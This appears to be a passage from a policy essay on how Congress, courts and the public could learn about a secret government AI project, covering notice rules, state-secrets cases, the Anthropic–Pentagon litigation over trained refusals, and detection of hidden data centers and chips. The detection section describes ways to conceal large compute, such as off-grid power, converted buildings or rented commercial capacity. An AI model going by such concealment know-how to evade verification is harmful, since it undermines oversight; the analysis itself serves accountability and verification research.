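On July 17, 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on an NSA program that intercepted the international communications of people in the United States without a warrant. Rockefeller had been the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee since January, but his staff said this was the first he had heard of the program, according to UPI (2005).

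That day he wrote Cheney a letter by hand, saying that the program raised "profound oversight issues". In the passage that Media Matters (2006) quotes, he said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer. The secrecy rules kept him from consulting staff or counsel on his own, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a copy in a secure place. EFF, a digital-rights group, quotes the reporter James Risen's finding of no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

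The program became public in December 2005. President Bush and his advisers suggested that Congress had vetted it in a series of briefings, but some Democrats who had attended said they had never approved it, as Shrader reported for the Associated Press. Rockefeller then released his letter.

Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, was unsympathetic. In a statement reported by The Washington Times (2005), he said that a senator has "significant tools" for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have pressed for a briefing of the whole committee, or held up other bills and nominations until he got one. The Constitution would even have protected him from prosecution for describing the program on the Senate floor, as it protected Senator Mike Gravel when he read from the Pentagon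 Papers at a subcommittee hearing in 1971.

But most of these tools require involving other people. To cut a program's funding, a senator has to persuade colleagues who don't know that it exists, without telling them why. He can object privately, but officials can ignore him, as Cheney apparently ignored Rockefeller. He can also speak publicly, though he might lose his access to secrets and would take the blame for any harm. Roberts was right that Rockefeller had power, but Rockefeller could have used much of it only by breaking secrecy or persuading the White House to relax it.

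A briefing on a secret AI model would be at least as hard to evaluate. Suppose officials told a senator that a model had broken into 70% of the computers on a practice network. She would need to know how well defended the computers were and whether a model already on sale could do as well. She would also need to know whether the testers had tried hard to bring out the model's full ability, because a weak test can give a capable model a low score. She might be able to ask the people briefing her, but they would usually be people who run the program and want it to continue.

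The Joint Committee dealt with this problem by employing its own technical staff, who had access to the same secrets as the members. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science, in 1995, and the GAO has only partly filled the gap. A few committee aides have clearances for special access programs, but one aide may have to follow an AI project along with dozens of other programs.

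The U.S. Code requires secrecy agreements for contractors and others outside the government who work on intelligence activities to state that the agreements do not bar disclosures to Congress. An engineer who thought her managers were giving legislators a misleading account could therefore go to Congress without breaking her agreement. She would still have to find a member or aide cleared to hear about her program, and the program's secrecy might prevent her from learning who was cleared.

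### One AI program under three labels

Suppose the Pentagon pays a company $3 billion over three years to train a model that finds and exploits flaws in foreign military networks.

If the program is classified in the ordinary way, no special notice rule applies. The Pentagon would describe it in the secret part of its budget request, which goes to the four Armed Services and Appropriations committees. These have about 170 members. Members of Congress don't need security clearances, although their aides do. Members outside these committees can often ask to read the secret parts of a defense bill, but few have. The main risk is that nobody notices the program. At $1 billion a year, it would be less than a thousandth of the Pentagon's latest budget request, and officials might list it under a broad heading such as cyber research.

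A frontier AI project would be harder for the committees to miss if it were a special access program, because the Pentagon would have to notify them of it by name a month in advance. But fewer aides could read the details, so members might have less help understanding them.

As a waived program, its details would go to at most twelve people, who couldn't discuss them with the rest of their committees.

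Under any of these labels, the law gives members much better information about money than about the model. The Pentagon's list of required details covers costs and milestones but not the number of chips, test results, or what the model has done since it went into service. Members might learn from a "brief description" that the model attacks networks, but not whether it does so better than a skilled person.

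Legislators would receive separate notices about some operations that used the model, but the notices would not have to mention it. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. If the CIA used the model in a tightly held covert action, the president could limit the notice to the Gang of Eight.

| Fact | Ordinary classified program | Special access program | Waived program |
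|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | About 170 members, if the budget papers list it separately | About 170 members, 30 days before it starts | At most 12 members in any detail |
| Scale | Cost only, to the same members | Cost and milestones, to the same members | Cost and milestones, to the same 12 |
| Capability | Members who ask, if the Pentagon answers | A brief description, to the same members | A brief description, to the same 12 |
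| Use | About 170 members for a sensitive military cyber operation, or 8 for a tightly held covert action | The same | The same |

The worst combination is a waived program that the CIA uses covertly. The twelve members who know about the model are the leaders of the defense panels, the eight who know about the operation are party leaders and the leaders of the intelligence committees, and no post is on both lists. Twenty senior members of Congress could have heard about the project without any of them knowing both how capable the model was and what the government had done with it. The executive branch could still truthfully say that it had informed Congress.

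### What Congress has asked for on advanced AI

The notice rules don't mention AI, but recent defense acts do. The fiscal 2026 act, which became law on December 18, 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. Its members are senior defense officials who must meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described the panel as a way to examine what AGI would mean for the military.

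The committee's job is mainly to look ahead. It has to forecast how AI will develop, assess what adversaries are doing, and propose policies for adopting advanced systems and limiting their risks. According to Lawfare, the act leaves AGI undefined. That is tolerable for planning, but it would be a serious gap if Congress wanted officials to report as soon as they had built AGI, because they could always argue that they hadn't.

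Another section of the act deals more directly with capability by creating a Pentagon team to set common standards for testing AI models, including their performance and security (Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). The Pentagon has to assess its major AI systems by 2028 and then brief Congress (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*). By then it may have replaced its present models several times. Intelligence agencies have to appoint chief AI officers and track how well their AI systems perform (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")*). The tracking should at least produce records the intelligence committees could ask to see.

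These provisions give Congress forecasts, standards and periodic briefings. They don't require anyone to tell Congress promptly that a government project has trained a frontier model, or that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Congress may not be able to fill this gap by asking questions, since CAISI did not resume publishing test reports after Congress asked about the missing ones.

The obvious place for a stronger rule is the annual defense act, which Congress has usually finished in December in recent years. The bipartisan Senate bill of October 2026 on large AI contractors could become part of the fiscal 2027 act or a later one. The Pentagon could learn more about private AI work through the bill's reporting requirements, but Congress would benefit only if the Pentagon had to pass the information on.

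### Britain and China

British ministers have twice kept a major nuclear weapons program from Parliament. In January 1947 Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers decided to build an atomic bomb without telling the full Cabinet. Parliament learned of the project in May 1948, when the defence minister, answering a question the government had arranged, said that research was continuing on all types of modern weapons, including atomic ones. He did not give the cost. When Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was surprised to find that Attlee's government had spent nearly £100 million on the project without Parliament noticing.

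The second program, Chevaline, was an upgrade to help Britain's submarine-launched missiles get past the defenses around Moscow. Conservative and Labour governments developed it through the 1970s and put its costs under general headings in the defense budget. The defense secretary, Francis Pym, revealed it to Parliament in January 1980, by which time the estimated cost had reached about £1 billion. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained in 1982 that it should have heard about such a large and troubled program much earlier. The Ministry of Defence then began sending Parliament regular statements on its biggest projects.

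Both cases happened under elected governments with a free press and an active opposition. Chevaline is the more worrying precedent for AI, because it outlasted several changes of government. American officials must tell some members of the minority party about a waived program. In Britain, most opposition leaders of the 1970s knew of Chevaline only if they had been ministers.

British oversight is stronger now, at least for intelligence. The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament, who can question the intelligence agencies in secret and read classified material. But the prime minister nominates its members and can remove passages from its reports before publication, and ministers can refuse to give it sensitive information. In 2019 the committee finished a report on Russian interference that did not appear until July 2020, after an election and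 a long delay in appointing new members.

The committee's remit is also narrow. It covers the main intelligence agencies and a few other bodies, such as the military's intelligence branch. It would include an AI project at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, but not one at the atomic weapons laboratory or at the science ministry's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Ordinary parliamentary committees oversee the laboratory and the institute, but they have no general right to see secret material. A British government could therefore decide how much Parliament learned about an AI project partly by choosing which organization ran it.

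China's legislature would be much less likely to find out. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology as well as defense, and information at the highest level can normally stay secret for up to thirty years. The law also puts the Communist Party in charge of secrecy work. The National People's Congress has almost 3,000 deputies, who meet in full for about a week each March and approve a defense budget that the government publishes mostly as a single total. A smaller Standing Committee meets throughout the year, but it answers to the same Party leadership that would have ordered the project, and no opposition party would be briefed. A few of the committee's members might know about a secret AI program through their positions in the Party or the military, but nobody would need to tell them about it as legislators.

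## What courts could see

Congress mostly learns about secret programs from officials who are supposed to report them. A court learns about one only if someone sues or the government prosecutes, but it can then order officials to produce evidence. Federal judges don't need security clearances, and they serve for life, so officials can't easily punish them for asking awkward questions.

Suppose a journalist suspects that the NSA is using a secret AI model to read her messages to sources abroad, and asks a federal court to stop it. She would face several obstacles before the judge saw any evidence about the model.

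### Proving an injury

A plaintiff would first need standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. A citizen's interest in having the government obey the law isn't enough.

William Richardson, a taxpayer, challenged the CIA's secret budget in court. The Constitution requires the government to publish a regular account of its spending, and he argued that the CIA's secrecy broke that rule. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he couldn't sue, because the secrecy affected him no more than anyone else. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that perhaps nobody could sue, and took this as a sign that the matter was for Congress and the voters. A taxpayer who sued to find out how much secret money went to AI would lose for the same reason.

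The journalist has a better claim because she says the government is watching her in particular, but she has to show it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights researchers challenged a 2008 law on intercepting foreigners' communications. They regularly spoke to likely targets, and some flew abroad to avoid using the phone. The Court ruled 5–4 that their fears depended on too many guesses, such as whether the government would target their contacts and whether it would use this law to do so. The cost of the flights didn't count because the plaintiffs had chosen to pay it. They had no way to prove their contacts were targets because the list was secret.

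Less than four months later, the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked an order that made a Verizon company hand over records of all its customers' calls. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a customer, sued within a week. The trial judge and the appeals court accepted that it had standing, and in May 2015 the appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized such bulk collection. The law on standing was the same as in *Clapper*, but this time the plaintiff had a document showing that the government had collected its records, and officials had confirmed it was real.

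A leak about an AI project might help the journalist less than the leaked Verizon order helped Verizon's customers. That order covered every customer, so each of them could prove an injury. A leaked test report could show that the NSA had a very good model for searching messages without showing whose messages the model had searched.

### The state secrets privilege

If she did establish standing, the government could claim the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would harm national security. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, lost a case this way. In 2017 an appeals court let it try to prove that the NSA was copying its internet traffic. In 2021 the same court ended the lawsuit because the government couldn't defend itself without revealing secrets.

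The modern procedure comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber had crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to give them the accident report or even show it to the judge. The Supreme Court sided with the Air Force and laid down three steps:

- The head of the department that controls the information must consider the matter personally and make a formal claim.
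- The judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim.
- If the claim succeeds, the evidence stays out of the case, however badly the other side needs it.

A judge can read the disputed evidence in private but doesn't have to, and the justices never read the accident report. The Air Force declassified it in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the engineers found it in 2000. It revealed almost nothing about the secret equipment, but it described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to make modifications that would have reduced the risk of one. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court refused in 2005, reasoning that officials might have honestly considered details of the bomber and its mission sensitive. That is possible,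 but a judge who had read the report in 1950 could have checked the secrecy claim and perhaps given the widows the pages about the engine.

A successful state secrets claim removes evidence, and the plaintiff may continue with whatever is left, but often the case ends. In 2010 an appeals court voted 6–5 to dismiss a suit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary. Five men said the company had planned the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. Much of the story was already public, but the majority thought the company couldn't defend itself without risking the disclosure of secrets. An AI company that supplied a model for a secret program might therefore get the same protection as the agency that used it.

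The Supreme Court considered the state secrets privilege twice in March 2022. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a Guantanamo prisoner wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. Journalists and a European court had already identified Poland, but the justices held that the government could still refuse to confirm it. *FBI v. Fazaga*, decided the next day, came from a suit by Muslims in California who said an FBI informant had spied on their mosques. They argued that the privilege had been replaced by a 1978 surveillance law that lets judges review secret evidence in private to decide whether surveillance was lawful. The Court unanimously rejected that argument but left open whether their case had to be dismissed.

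Together these rulings would make the journalist's position very difficult. Even if a newspaper published an accurate account of the AI model, the government could still keep its own confirmation out of court. The judge might read a classified statement describing the model and how the NSA used it, then dismiss the case without telling the journalist what the statement contained.

### A contract dispute over a secret program

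An AI company could more easily prove an injury, because it would know about its own contract. But courts refuse to hear some lawsuits over secret contracts. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the estate of William Lloyd sued for wages that Lloyd said President Lincoln had promised him for spying on the Confederacy. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because a lawsuit would reveal the contract, which both sides had agreed to keep secret. In 2005 it applied the same rule to two former spies who said the CIA had broken a promise to support them.

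If the contract is public and only the work is secret, the best guide is *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011). In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop a stealth aircraft, the A-12. The project ran late and over budget, so the Navy canceled it in 1991 and demanded about $1.35 billion back. The companies blamed the government for not sharing what it knew about stealth from other programs, and wanted about $1.2 billion more. The courts could not test that defense without exposing military secrets. The Supreme Court therefore left both sides where they had been when the lawsuit began, so the companies kept the money they had already been paid but got no more.

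Leaving both sides where they are can favor either one, depending on who holds what when the case starts. Suppose a company licenses a model for a classified program on the condition that nobody uses it for mass surveillance of Americans, and later learns that an agency has broken the condition. If the model is already running on government computers, the agency can continue, and the company probably couldn't switch it off. Anthropic told the US District Court for the Northern District of California, without contradiction, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. But if the company hasn't yet delivered its next model, it can refuse to do so, and the government would struggle to win damages in a case that it couldn't argue without secrets.

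A company that cares about usage limits should therefore rely on its control over future deliveries more than on its right to sue. Relying on that control is also risky, since Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

### Asking for the records

The journalist could instead request records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the agency refused. The journalist would have standing because Congress gave everyone a right to request records, and a refusal injures the requester.

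Two exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act would cover most of a secret AI project. Exemption 1 protects information properly classified under an executive order. Exemption 3 protects information that another law tells agencies to withhold, including Restricted Data and nearly anything about the NSA's activities. A judge can read the records privately and order an agency to release improperly classified information, but judges usually defer to an official's sworn explanation. In 2012, a trial judge in Washington ordered the release of a short document about trade negotiations, but the appeals court reversed him the next year.

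Lawyers call an agency's refusal to confirm or deny that records exist a Glomar response, after the Glomar Explorer, the CIA's submarine-salvage ship. The CIA gave this response to a reporter who asked about its efforts to suppress news stories about the ship. Courts can reject a Glomar response when officials have already disclosed the information. In 2013 an appeals court ruled that the CIA could no longer refuse to say whether it had any records about drone strikes, because the president and other officials had discussed the strikes in public. The CIA then had to acknowledge that it had records, but the courts let it withhold nearly all of them.

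The Pentagon was able to withhold records of Project Maven, a program begun in 2017 to analyze drone video with AI, without claiming they were classified. The Intercept, a news site, asked for records of Google's work on the project. In 2019 the Pentagon replied that it had found about 5,000 pages and would release none. It cited a law protecting unclassified information that would reveal weaknesses in critical military infrastructure, such as the security of explosives or pipelines. Some of the pages may have fit that description, but it is hard to believe all of them did. The refusal still gave outsiders a rough idea of how much paperwork the project had produced, which a Glomar response would not have done.

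The Act covers only agencies' records, not an AI company's own files or those of the president's closest advisers, so a project run by the National Security Council staff would fall largely outside it. The FBI can go further than a Glomar response for some intelligence records and treat them as if the Act did not apply.

Other disclosure laws can at least stop officials from destroying evidence. In November 2026 three watchdog groups sued over Project Meridian, a Pentagon advisory panel on emerging technology co-led by Elon Musk, arguing that it was breaking a law on open meetings and records. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reported that Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon on November 23 to preserve the panel's emails, texts, drafts and recordings. The Pentagon had already promised to keep them. But Defense Daily's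 *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* reported that Jackson regarded the promise as a request for trust without verification, and she didn't know how long the contractor running the project kept its files. Her order would preserve the records in case the groups win, but it doesn't give anyone access to them.

### Courts that already handle secrets

Secrecy usually hurts the plaintiff in a civil case, but in a criminal case it can hurt the government, because a defendant has a right to evidence that helps him. Before 1980, some defendants threatened to reveal secrets at trial to get their charges dropped. Congress responded with the Classified Information Procedures Act. Under the act, the judge decides before trial, in a closed hearing if necessary, which secrets the defense needs. Prosecutors can offer a summary or admit certain facts instead, if the defendant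 can still defend himself about as well. If the judge finds the substitute inadequate and the attorney general still refuses to disclose the secret, the judge can dismiss the charges.

In 1989, a judge dismissed the whole case against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica whom prosecutors had charged with lying about aid to Nicaraguan rebels. The attorney general had refused to release information that the judge considered essential to the defense. If the government charged an engineer with stealing a secret model's weights, she might similarly argue that she needed the model's test results to show that the theft did little harm. The jury might hear an agreed one-sentence description of what the model could do, and her lawyers would need clearances to see more.

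The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is better evidence that judges can be trusted with secrets. Congress created it in 1978 to approve surveillance inside the United States. The chief justice picks its eleven judges from the ordinary federal courts, and they routinely read highly classified applications. The most famous leak of one of its orders came from Edward Snowden, who did not work for the court.

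The court's weakness is that it normally hears only the government. In roughly its first three decades, it rejected about a dozen of more than 30,000 applications. That record makes it look more compliant than it is, because officials often change or withdraw an application after a judge objects. But the judges depend heavily on what the government tells them. In 2009 Judge Reggie Walton found that for nearly three years the NSA had misdescribed to the court its searches of Americans' phone records. The agency explained that nobody there had fully understood how the system worked. This could easily happen again with a large AI system, since even its developers often can't explain its behavior.

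The phone-records program is also a fair test of what hearing from an opposing side adds. The surveillance court's judges approved the program repeatedly from 2006. In the ACLU's case, which both sides argued, the trial judge upheld the program but the appeals court found it illegal. In 2015 Congress told the surveillance court to appoint an outside lawyer or expert in cases that raise new or significant legal questions, unless the court finds that inappropriate. Congress also required officials to review the court's important opinions for public release.

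If the NSA used an AI model to search messages it had collected under the court's supervision, the judges could ask how the model worked and whom it affected. They would have no role in training the model or in most of its uses against foreigners overseas.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic avoided most of these obstacles when it sued the Pentagon in March 2026. It could show that it was losing business, its work for the military was public, and the government had announced its punishment on social media. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reproduces the appeals court's docket to late August, and no entry is labeled classified or sealed. The judges therefore seem to have decided a national-security dispute over AI mainly on public filings.

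Anthropic filed two lawsuits because Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk under two laws. One covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Anthropic challenged that declaration before Judge Rita Lin in California, along with President Trump's order that every federal agency stop using the company's products. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

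Lin's August judgment shows how much an ordinary lawsuit can uncover. Anthropic saw the internal papers behind Hegseth's decision only after it sued. All of the government's reasoning was in one four-page memo, including a warning that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. When Anthropic's executives swore that this was impossible, the government offered no evidence against them and argued instead that a future model might contain hidden changes. Emails also showed that the Pentagon's negotiator told Anthropic "we are very close here" on March 4, a day after the formal designation. Lin acknowledged that courts owe the government deference on national security but, quoting the Supreme Court, wrote that this does not mean "abdication of the judicial role".

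The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a conflict. On September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Judge Gregory Katsas read "manipulate" to include training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

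The different wording of the two laws explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, while Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Lin was also reviewing much broader measures, including a ban on any business between Anthropic and military contractors, and these are harder to explain as a choice of supplier. On the technical risks, Lin rejected the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, whereas Katsas worried about refusals trained into the model before delivery. Katsas's worry is more reasonable technically, though it applies to any company that trains a model to refuse requests.

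On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, though, and full-court rehearings are rare. The request still appeared to be pending in late November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's judgment blocks the wider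 ban. Both sides agreed to pause the government's appeal of her earlier preliminary injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The litigation shows that judges will examine a national-security decision about AI, and that the government can lose. It is weaker evidence about a secret project, because the government didn't need to hide its relationship with Anthropic. The judges also learned little about what the military had done with Claude. The D.C. Circuit's April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), mentioned only "various military operations". One of them was central to the dispute because the Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in it. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself put press reports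 into the record identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

### What a judge could learn and what a judge could publish

A judge can learn much more about a secret AI project than she can tell the public.

| Fact | What a judge could learn | What could become public |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Often, from a classified statement supporting a secrecy claim; not if the case fails on standing or the *Totten* rule | Usually only what officials have already acknowledged |
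| Scale | The cost, if the dispute is about money; rarely the number of chips | The price of an unclassified contract, or a count of withheld pages |
| Capability | What officials or company witnesses describe, if the case depends on it | A general description, or an agreed summary at a criminal trial |
| Use | The most detail in surveillance and criminal cases | Parts of a court opinion after officials have reviewed it |

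What a secret model can do would be the hardest fact for a judge to check. Like a senator, she would need an expert's help to assess a secret test report, and the expert would need a clearance from the government that was defending the project. Judges would find it easier to understand how the government used the model, since they are used to deciding whether an agency searched someone's messages lawfully.

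## What the public could infer from outside

A senator or a judge can ask to see secret documents, but everyone else has to rely on evidence that a project unavoidably leaves, such as a power line or a physicist who has stopped publishing.

### When researchers stop publishing

Georgy Flerov, the Soviet physicist who noticed the silence over fission in 1942, knew what to look for because he had helped to discover two years earlier that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Other physicists should have wanted to discuss that result. Flerov was a Red Army officer by 1942 and, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, noticed the silence after some recent foreign journals reached him by chance.

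Flerov had good reason to infer that the West was building a bomb, because papers on fission had stopped appearing altogether. *Scientists with a secret* (Physics Today, 1976) recounts that one group of physicists tried to restrict news of chain reactions in the spring of 1939, but others kept publishing into 1940. Flerov therefore knew what normal output looked like. War work such as radar could explain why some physicists had stopped publishing, but not why nobody was publishing on fission.

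Flerov could infer from the silence that a project probably existed, but not how large it was or how close it was to producing a bomb. His inference may have had little effect on Soviet policy. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw his letter, and Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the bomb work there.

The same test would be much weaker for AI because companies already keep so much secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, and other companies have become similarly guarded. A researcher who stops publishing has most likely joined one of them. Suppose an outsider tracks 2,000 leading authors, and 200 of them stop publishing in a normal year. If a secret project hired 50 more, the total would rise to 250, but ordinary hiring by a start-up might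 explain the same increase. The 50 would stand out if they shared a narrow specialty or had all moved to the same town. Universities might be a better place to look, since academics still publish. If every university group working on one training method stopped publishing at once, that would resemble what Flerov saw.

A project could defeat this test by letting its staff publish harmless papers or by leaving them in their old jobs under a classified contract.

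Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, also suggest watching for a laboratory that suddenly attracts far more money, a nationalistic turn in a government's AI policy, or opaque public funding for private partnerships. They thought that a secret American or Chinese crash program to build AGI would have started persistent rumors, and took the lack of rumors as evidence that there was no such program. That was reasonable in 2020, when no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year. By 2026 all their warning signs had appeared in public, so the signs no longer distinguish a secret project from the ordinary AI boom. There are also so many rumors about AI that another one would prove little.

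### Power, cooling and chips

Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public database of large AI data centers. Its *Methodology* explains that these differ from warehouses and factories in combining outdoor or rooftop cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The researchers usually begin with a lead. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the area, found freshly cleared land, and matched the new buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

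By July 2026 the database covered 99 sites, whose computers could draw 15.7 gigawatts in total, according to Epoch AI. In November the group estimated that it had found 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Most of the rest is probably not secret, because the group focuses on the largest sites and on the United States. It is expanding its coverage abroad, and in November it published a report on a Huawei data center at Horinger in China (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). Chinese sites can be harder to recognize because their substations are often inside buildings.

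Finding a site without a lead is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images as poorly suited to this, but good for following construction at a known site. In April 2025, for example, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of a data center in the United Arab Emirates were complete, but images suggest they were still only nearing completion in August.

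*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews how small a data center must be to escape detection by outsiders. The clearest figures come from a program Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers in satellite images. It identified every one in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, and missed all four that drew less. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single study. A searcher would also need to know how often such a program flags ordinary buildings by mistake, because even a low rate would produce many false alarms across a whole country.

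Small sites are hard to find because their cooling looks ordinary. A building with 10,000 H100s can be fairly small, but it needs large cooling towers or chillers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 200,000 square feet have a cooling tower. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips could belong to a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders couldn't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one with close to 100,000 would be difficult to hide. An operator might choose a building that already has a reason to use a lot of power. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has converted one into a data center. They think it unlikely that any large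 data center currently runs on buried power lines. But a government could perhaps generate its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that an underwater data center would be hard to find with current methods.

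Concealment should also get easier, because chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as they did the year before. If that continues, work that takes 300 megawatts today will take less than 30 in five years.

Chip sales provide a separate check. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the others too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million chips would still be enough for several very large secret projects. Scher and colleagues argue that even classified programs have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, but their argument concerns governments that can demand a manufacturer's sales records. The public must rely on analysts' estimates, which may show that Amazon bought a chip but not who is using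 it.

### What a 300-megawatt site could train

Suppose an outsider finds a 300-megawatt site whose user is unknown. At 1.5 kilowatts per AI chip, including cooling and other equipment, it could hold about 200,000 chips. Real sites of about this size exist. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimated that a Google data center in Nebraska had the computing power of 199,000 H100s and used 237 megawatts for its computers alone.

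If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds, the site performs:

200,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 7,776,000 ≈ 6 × 10^26 operations

The assumed speed is about a fifth of an H100's theoretical maximum for the arithmetic that most frontier training uses. Chips in a large training run fall well short of that maximum, partly because they spend time waiting for data from each other.

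xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the largest published estimate for any model at the time. The site could therefore match the biggest known training run of 2025 in one season. It probably couldn't match the biggest of 2026 that quickly, because the computing used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. On that trend, a leading model in mid-2026 would have taken around 2.5 × 10^27 operations, which the site would need a full year to perform.

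The estimate could be far off even if the site's purpose is known. Epoch AI calculates a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans, and thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For this site, that error alone gives a range of roughly 4 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^26 operations. The type of chip may matter more. Google's Nebraska site should have about 4.5 times as much computing power by late 2028, while the electricity its computers use rises by only two-thirds. Epoch AI often infers the type of chip from what the site's owner has been buying, which wouldn't work if the owner were secret.

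Even a perfect estimate would not reveal what the project's models could do. The site might have spent the 90 days answering customers' questions, simulating warheads or repeating a training run that kept failing. If it did train a model, it might have used a secret method that needed far less computing. The project might also have downloaded a model's open weights or stolen private ones, then trained the model further to attack computer networks. This could take a small fraction of the computing used to train the original model, so a small site might produce a very dangerous model. Official test results could have helped outsiders judge the models' abilities, but CAISI has stopped publishing its results.

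The method fails almost completely if the project rents space in an ordinary commercial data center. An agency might use 20,000 of a site's 200,000 chips. In 90 days, those chips could perform 6 × 10^25 operations, about three times the usual estimate for training GPT-4, and nothing outside the building would change. Outsiders may not even know who a commercial site's main user is. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of Google's Nebraska site, but marks this as "speculative". Some buildings' capacity is also hard to judge from outside. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

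Epoch AI argues that the Manhattan Project is a poor comparison for AI, because something as large as a modern data center is much harder to keep secret. This is true of the data center's location, but a government could still hide its purpose, as the Army did at Oak Ridge.

### Leaks and whistleblowers

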